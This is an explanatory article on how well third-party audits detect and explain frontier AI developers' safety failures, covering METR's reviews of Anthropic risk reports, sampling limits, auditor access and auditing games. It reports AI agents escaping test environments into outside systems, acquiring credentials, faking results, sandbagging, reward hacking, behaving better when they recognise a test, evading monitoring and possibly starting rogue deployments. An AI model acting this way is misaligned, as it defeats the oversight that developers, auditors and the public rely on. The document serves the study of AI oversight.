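# How well third-party audits detect and explain AI developers' safety failures

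## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

A third-party audit of an AI developer is a check of the developer's safety claims, systems or practices against a standard, by an organisation that the developer neither owns nor governs. "Developer" here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Much of the evidence behind these companies' safety claims is confidential, and understanding it takes expertise that most customers, insurers and legislators lack. An auditor sees some of that evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use. Accountants have long done the same for company finances. Audits of AI developers are only a few years old, and their terms still vary between audits.

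### Audit, verification, evaluation

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest attempt at a shared vocabulary. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. It defines verification as confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it.

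In everyday use, "evaluation" has a narrower meaning, which is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and study its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. OpenAI sorts the claims that such tests address into three groups: whether a model has a particular capability, how well a safeguard withstands attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. An audit uses these tests as evidence, along with documents, interviews and records of decisions. A model can do well on every test while its developer fails the audit, for example because the developer promised further tests and never ran them.

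Brundage and colleagues use the phrase "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous work based on deep access to non-public information. They judged that such auditing did not yet fully exist at the end of 2025, but they counted one review by the nonprofit METR among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. Their definition excludes a company's internal audit team, no matter how independent it is of the product teams.

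An audit also needs criteria to check the developer against. Brundage and colleagues found no accepted set that was detailed enough. Auditors can draw on regulation, industry practice and the developer's own documents. The most important of these documents are the safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer measures and what it will do at set thresholds, and the risk report, a written argument about how much risk its models pose.

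### Detecting a failure and explaining it

A safety failure can be a harmful or unauthorised event, such as an AI system deleting files without being asked to. It can be a safeguard that did not work, even if no harm followed. It can also be an untrue safety claim or a commitment the developer did not keep.

An auditor usually starts from a claim and checks whether it is true, whereas an incident investigator starts from a known event and works back to its causes. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, gets out of a test environment that its operators believed they had sealed, and breaks into another company's computers. Someone who notices this has detected a failure. If they then find that the environment had an open internet connection, they have found the immediate cause, the last condition that let the incident happen. That doesn't explain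 why the agent looked for a way out, or why no one had checked the connection. To explain those, an investigator has to examine training, engineering or management. A root cause is a condition in one of these areas that, if corrected, would prevent this incident and others like it.

An audit can record a model's behaviour without explaining it. Early in 2026, Anthropic told METR that its model Claude Opus 4.6 tended to acquire API keys, the credentials that let a program use an online service, and that this tendency had no clear source. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists it among examples of clearly misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intended.

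METR treats detecting failures and explaining them as separate jobs. It wants developers to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing that work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It argues that outsiders need to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find the causes of such behaviour.

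### One audit from start to finish

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how it was produced. Anthropic's risk report had argued that the risk of sabotage from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means misaligned actions a model takes autonomously that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

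Anthropic and METR first agreed on scope and terms. The risk report covered nine routes to sabotage, from backdoors in code to poisoned training data for later models, but not other dangers, such as helping novices make biological weapons. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and on the passages Anthropic meant to withhold from the public version. Because a mutual non-disclosure agreement covered the work, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. Developers and evaluators generally negotiate such contracts case by case, and Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, under which they disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest.

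A small team at METR received the unredacted draft on 20 August 2025. Anthropic later shared a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold in its safety framework. METR was allowed to question staff in a shared chat channel and to speak with Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, which had tested an early version of the model.

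To gather evidence beyond these papers, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which its judgement would rest, and asked whether the company could confirm each one, with a short explanation. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out of its reasoning but still act on them, which makes the reasoning much less useful as evidence. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

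METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It had to take some figures on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown.

When drafting its findings, METR judged each main claim on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where a critical objection would probably have affected the report's key conclusion. Anthropic responded over successive drafts. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic then addressed many of them, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, a few of them new.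 Brundage and colleagues would formalize this exchange by setting points at which a developer may correct errors or add evidence, recording the developer's objections, and using arbitration when the two sides cannot agree.

Redaction, in an audit, is the removal of material from the auditor's published report at the developer's demand. METR also had to judge the cuts Anthropic had made to its own report. It considered how extensive the cuts were, whether the stated reasons for them held, whether they fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed. METR found the cuts justified on balance, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic made no changes to METR's text, which was published on 28 October, ten weeks after the audit began.

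The review of Claude Opus 4.6 followed the same steps in less than half the time. METR received the draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. This time Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, and METR hopes to remove that right from future reviews. During publication review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic trains its models. METR (2026) published both versions of the review on 12 March.

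### The kinds of outside scrutiny

A review of this sort checks the developer's own case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, calls this confirmation. The Forum distinguishes it from robustness work, in which outsiders use their own methods, and from supplementation, in which they provide expertise or capacity that the developer is short of. Supplementation is closer to hired help than to an audit because its main purpose is not to assess safety claims.

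Robustness work mostly happens shortly before a model's release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol using two versions of the model, its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test.

Other third-party assessments cover more than a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Such reviews are still largely a proposal.

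Embedded evaluators are the newest form of third-party audit. They work inside a developer over a long period, with access close to an employee's, so they can observe training and speak with staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's first agreements but says they give less than the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

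| Kind of scrutiny | What outsiders examine | For how long | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release model test | A model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards | Often days; 4 business days in the example (NPR) | SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra |
| Review of a risk report | The developer's written argument and the evidence for it | About four to ten weeks in METR's two reviews | METR's review on Claude Opus 4.6 |
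| Compliance review of a safety framework | Whether the developer does what its framework promises | No established length | Largely a proposal |
| Company-wide assessment | Risks from AI agents in use inside the developer | A one-month assessment window (METR) | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
| Incident investigation | Transcripts (records of an agent's actions and reasoning), staff accounts, training conditions | No established length | METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face incident |
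| Embedded evaluator | Training, internal use, safeguards, and the staff responsible for them | Months; four for Apollo Research at OpenAI (thezvi) | Accenture at Anthropic |

### Who the evaluators are

The same few names recur across these arrangements.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests what models can do autonomously and reviews developers' risk reports. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, as TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts.
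- Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would catch them at it.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.
- Transluce is a nonprofit AI lab under the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. It studies, among other things, how models change their behaviour according to whom they believe they are talking to.
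- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for auditing. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, belongs to it.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release, as does its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Why demand rose in 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. MeriTalk reported that on 30 July a coalition of policy, safety and research groups asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the OpenAI case. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed that outside evaluators inside the companies confirm the slowdown. Krywko (2026),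 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observed that this relied heavily on a field with no standard for a rigorous audit.

At the end of September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document pledging to work with an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI linked that pledge to the agreements it signed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months. The pool of evaluators is still small. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

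## How access and sampling limit what an auditor can detect

An auditor can detect a safety failure only if four conditions hold. The failure must fall within the scope of the audit, meaning the questions, systems and dates the auditor may examine. It must leave a trace, such as a log entry, a memo or a pattern in a model's answers. The trace must be in the sample the auditor looks at, and the auditor must recognise it as evidence of a failure.

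However careful the work, METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report could not have found a gap in the safeguards against help with biological weapons, because that was outside its scope. A decision that two managers make in conversation may also leave no evidence for an auditor to find.

An auditor detects a failure only if it is in scope, leaves a trace, appears in the sample and is recognised. The chance of detection is the product of the chances of these four conditions, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. With invented chances of 80%, 90%, 95% and 70% respectively, the auditor would have a 48% chance of detecting the failure.

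### What a clean sample can rule out

AI systems produce far more transcripts than people can read, so auditors work from samples. Suppose that a share *p* of all transcripts shows a certain failure, and that the auditor draws *n* of them at random. Each transcript is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

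1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs in 1 transcript out of 10,000, an auditor who reads 1,000 transcripts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 9.5%, of seeing it at least once. The chance rises to 95% if the auditor reads 30,000. A failure this rare can still matter a great deal, because a system that handles a million tasks a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

An auditor who finds no instance of a failure in *n* randomly sampled records can say with 95% confidence that it affects no more than about 3 in every *n* records. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a failure affects a fraction *p* of records, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

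| Records in the sample | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 failure | Chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 failure | Highest failure rate a clean sample leaves open (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 3% | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure it reads. If it recognises only half of them, *p* in the formula halves. The chance of catching the 1-in-10,000 failure with 30,000 transcripts then falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor needs 60,000 transcripts to get back to 95%.

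The formula also assumes that the records are independent, and test transcripts often aren't. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit method that Anthropic uses on its own models. The method produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions. If a failure depends entirely on the instruction, three transcripts from one instruction give the auditor little more information than one would. A clean result would then rule out rates above roughly 1 in 233 instead of 1 in 700. Even that limit would apply only to the kind of scenario the testers wrote, which may differ a good deal from what customers or employees ask of the model.

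The formula does not hold when the developer chooses the sample. The chance of detection then depends on the share of failures among the records the developer hands over, which need not be close to *p*. If that share is zero, the auditor will find no failures at any sample size, and 30,000 clean transcripts are no better evidence than 30. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer might supply only the transcripts that its privacy rules allow it to share, or only those from products with full logging. To apply the rule of three, the auditor needs a complete index of the records and has to make the random draw itself. Developers can also report only their flattering test results. To prevent this, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, recommend that evaluators keep access to the same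 version of a model over time so that they can repeat the developer's runs.

Auditors sometimes choose suspicious records on purpose. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders who rerun a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. This finds more failures per hour than random sampling, but an auditor who also wants to estimate how common failures are has to take a separate random sample.

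### The financial auditors' risk model

Financial auditors use a formula of their own to decide how much testing is enough:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material misstatement, an error large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on those accounts. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it.

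Auditors cannot change a client's inherent or control risk, so they estimate both and adjust their own testing. If an auditor estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and wants audit risk no higher than 5%, it can accept a detection risk of up to 12.5% (0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125). A client with weaker controls would need more testing.

The audit risk model assumes that auditors can estimate how often errors arise and how often controls fail, that they share an idea of how large an error must be to count, and that they can lower detection risk by examining more. Accountants can draw on long experience and professional standards for all of this. The division into inherent, control and detection risk carries over well to AI developers, but the numerical estimates do not, because auditors have only a few years of known failures to estimate from and no agreed threshold for what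 counts as material. An AI auditor also cannot simply examine more when the developer decides what it may see.

Multiplying the developer's and the auditor's separate chances of missing a failure gives the chance that both miss it only if the auditor's chance doesn't depend on whether the developer missed it. That independence is doubtful for AI developers. If an auditor sees only the transcripts that the developer's monitoring software flagged, for example, any failure the software misses is also absent from the auditor's sample. Detection risk for those failures is 100%, and the audit adds nothing to the developer's own checks in finding them.

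### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that access determines what an audit can find. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had worked mainly with black-box access, sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. White-box access also lets auditors inspect the model's inner workings and train it further, and grey-box access allows a limited part of this. Casper and colleagues coined "outside-the-box access" for everything else the developer knows, including training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They concluded that readers cannot interpret an audit's result without knowing which kinds of access the auditor had.

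An auditor who can only query a model can still find harmful answers, safeguards that fail under pressure, and abilities the developer has underestimated. Failures triggered only by unusual inputs tend to stay hidden, because no tester can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues write that queries can show that a failure exists, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee there are none. An auditor with only this access also can't test a content filter separately from the model behind it. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since the reasons language models give for their answers are often not the real ones.

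The quality of black-box access varies a good deal. Charnock and colleagues list several additions that still count as black-box, including the model's raw chain of thought, the option to switch off filters, and a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. With these, an auditor can tell whether a model was unable to do something or declined to do it. An auditor limited to the public product can easily mistake the effect of its filters for a limit of the model, and query caps may keep the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

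*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for using queries as evidence because their results show how a system would behave in practice, whatever its internal design, and expose fewer of the developer's secrets than deeper access would. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who argue that queries are insufficient but do not suggest that auditors could do without them.

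A model's internals include its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Access to internals makes an auditor less dependent on sampling the model's answers. If the developer reveals the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, the auditor can estimate how likely a harmful answer is without waiting for the model to produce one. If the developer also lets the auditor train the model further, training on a few examples can bring back dangerous abilities that the developer's safety training had only suppressed.

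Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which the model didn't do this, but one with access to activations can check whether they encode the user's politics. If no classifier can distinguish conservative from liberal users by the activations, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, and thorough analysis of a large model is still an unsolved problem.

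Developers worry that white-box access could leak their models. While lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. They propose that auditors either work on site in a secure room or run their analyses through an interface on the developer's servers, which would not let them copy the weights.

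Training data can show an auditor where a failure came from. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor can also look for test questions that leaked into training, which would inflate the model's scores, or for material that someone planted to corrupt the model. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. A developer can list the topics it excluded, estimate how much hazardous material got past its filters, or let the auditor search the data under supervision. Only the last allows the auditor to check the developer's account. But the data alone do not show what the model learned, so the auditor still has to test the model's behaviour.

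Testing a model cannot show an auditor that the company broke a promise to run a safety test, so the auditor has to check internal records such as test reports, incident logs and minutes of decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by tests of one component, because risk also comes from governance and from models that the company uses internally and never releases. Records can also correct misleading test results. Some developers report only results obtained with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. Charnock and colleagues note that full test reports would reveal this.

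What an auditor can detect also depends on whether it only reads the developer's records or reruns the tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a reviewer who reads the design of a test can discover that it measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology when the question is whether a model could help build a weapon. The same reviewer will miss mistakes in how the developer ran the test, which only show up when someone reruns it. Some auditors get much less than a report. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such a statement commits the developer to a claim, but the auditor has no way to check it. Even complete records leave out failures that nobody at the company noticed.

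Staff interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a check that a team skipped to meet a deadline or a warning that a manager dismissed. Direct questions also test a company's claims. METR could hardly have learned by querying the model that Anthropic's first answer about chain-of-thought training was doubtful. But interviews cannot reveal what staff do not know or will not say. They can also give a biased sample, because people who volunteer to talk, as METR's one interviewee did, may differ from those who don't.

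Lack of time limits how well an auditor can use the access it has. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer audit, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may differ slightly from the one the auditor tested.

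### Searching for planted flaws

Real audits cannot yield a detection rate because nobody knows how many failures they missed. Researchers instead run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways the developer did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

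People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but the AI agents described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* can repeat it from scratch as often as researchers like. A single agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The most useful tools were a search function for the training data and methods for reading the model's internals, which supports the case for giving auditors more than query access. The agent may do worse on other models, since Anthropic had also used this game to develop it. Another Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many transcripts to identify them.

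AuditBench allowed a larger-scale comparison of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slant towards Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to it. An investigator agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and in most set-ups had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any was right.

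With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue, so it needed only black-box access. Tools that read or altered the target's internals were less effective than this one, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. It led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

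Sheshadri and colleagues trace much of the difference in these results to how the agent used its tools, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear against the claim that white-box access detects more. When they gave the agent a simpler version of the text-completion tool, it did not try the tool at all in two thirds of runs. In another case, the model had a planted habit of faking solutions to programming-contest problems. The agent had evidence from the model's internals that pointed to such problems, but it failed to recognise the evidence's relevance and still asked generic questions about coding. More capable agents may close some of this gap. For now, the benchmark suggests that access to internals helps an auditor little without good methods for using it.

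One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to say it worked there. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

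How the researchers had planted a behaviour affected the success rate as much as the tools did. The success rate across all tools averaged 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so an auditor cannot apply the benchmark's success rates to a new model.

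### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would report a problem in a sound model. It also hides false alarms by allowing the auditor ten guesses. In a real audit, even if one guess were correct, someone would have to investigate the other nine.

False alarms matter most when real flaws are rare. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 have a certain flaw, and a method catches 90% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 9 flawed models and 99 sound ones, so only one in twelve flagged models would have the flaw.

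*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its true ability in a test. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of the five odd but harmless habits as a distraction. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify which models sandbagged. They could read transcripts, query the models and examine their activations, but not train them.

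The auditing team judged one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, but put the chance that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging at more than 90%. It considered only the other sandbagger fit for deployment. Measurements of the models' activations would have led to somewhat better judgements, but they had also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them.

The team then received 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the hidden ability of the sandbagger it had missed, which let the team identify it. The team also cleared one harmless model but lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger, leaving it with two correct verdicts out of five. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that the same technique would probably have exposed the second sandbagger too, if the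 team had had time to try it. They caution that one team and so few models cannot establish a general detection rate. But their results show that experienced people with access to a model's internals can be confident and still miss a sandbagger or flag a harmless model.

Treutlein and colleagues report a much better result on an easier task. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real pre-release audits received the three sabotaging models, two benign versions, and the output of an automated auditing agent. He classified all five models correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each sabotaging model and below 50% for the benign ones.

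The agent alone exposed only one of the three. It almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into a summary and average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An outside auditor who receives only a summary of such a test could therefore miss a failure that is plain in the transcripts. Reading transcripts would help less with sabotage that looks like honest mistakes. Treutlein and colleagues expect that auditors would have to detect it by comparing average performance across many tasks, which they have not seen their automated agents do well. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test.

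### From a planted flaw to a whole company

An auditing game can show that a certain method, with certain access, can find a certain kind of flaw. If good auditors fail, a clean result from the same method deserves little confidence. It is less clear whether the games make auditing look easier or harder than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow behaviour changes only a small part of a model, so planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during ordinary training. Taylor and colleagues note that planted sandbagging may in some ways be harder to detect than accidental sandbagging, because the model does not need to reason about it in writing.

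Players in an auditing game also know what they are looking for, which in AuditBench is always exactly one planted behaviour. An auditor of a real developer doesn't know how many failures there are, if any, or whether they are in a model, a safeguard or a management decision.

The games test only whether auditors can find and recognise a flaw in a model they already have. They involve no contract limiting the scope, no missing logs and no reluctant staff. Examining these models would not reveal an open internet connection in a supposedly sealed test environment. To measure how well auditors find such failures, researchers would have to plant errors in a developer's records and procedures, with the developer's consent but without the auditor's knowledge.

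## What audits have found, and how other failures came to light

Auditing games show what auditors can find when someone has planted a flaw for them. The record of real audits is short, and much of it comes from METR. METR's list of its assessments begins in March 2023 with tests of GPT-4 and Claude. It includes only tests of individual models until autumn 2025, when METR also began reviewing developers' own reasoning about risk. By the end of October 2026, METR had published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one assessment of four companies.

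Most findings in these documents are faults in an argument, where the developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. A few are faults in a safeguard, such as monitoring software that an agent could evade. Hardly any are serious events that the developer hadn't already noticed, such as an agent entering another organisation's computers without permission. The public knows about serious events mostly because developers disclosed them.

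### Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, after a review with broad access to unpublished material, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR (2025) disagreed mainly about what Anthropic's tests could rule out. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the tests, because the model might act on a bad aim without writing it out in its chain of thought. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly. It advised Anthropic to track incidents, run more tests and filter its training data.

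Besides that objection to the argument, the 2025 review exposed a doubtful factual claim in Anthropic's answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. Anthropic revised the answer after METR asked for details. This is one of the clearest cases of an outsider's question changing what a developer believed about its own model.

For the review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR again read the unredacted risk report, along with a draft of an internal Anthropic review. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests of whether a model behaves as intended. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may then behave better than they otherwise would. METR thought this could have weakened the results.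 It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar misbehaviour had gone undetected.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's tests.

METR gave its harshest verdict on 8 May 2026, when it found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support one of its conclusions. In that section, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Anthropic shared non-public material for this review too, and METR reused some from an earlier one.

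Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the results provided little information about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. In METR's own survey of 349 technical workers about early-2026 AI tools, the median respondent reported that the tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer in its survey as a negative one, which METR classed as a significant issue.

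METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Anthropic had asked whether the model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research before that point, which could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless accepted Anthropic's conclusion, though it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. Since the release of Opus 4.6, however, METR's own tests had indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and no one had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, a second version written to cover changes Anthropic planned to make, still held that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That was METR's main finding, and someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would have missed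 it.

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Two of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears in all contexts and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which was METR's concern in March.

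METR had less material for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's position as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low. A review like this can test whether the claims follow from the evidence the developer presents, but it cannot independently discover that the evidence is incomplete. In November, after an assessment with much deeper access, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

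METR's repeated agreement on the level of risk may support Anthropic's estimates, but less strongly than it appears to, because in March and May METR relied partly on the absence of publicly known incidents. That argument depends on how reliably incidents are detected, which none of the four reviews was designed to measure.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, started from how companies used AI instead of from a document they had written. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to the most capable model it used internally, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was advancing inside the company.

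METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means (the harmful things they were able to do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

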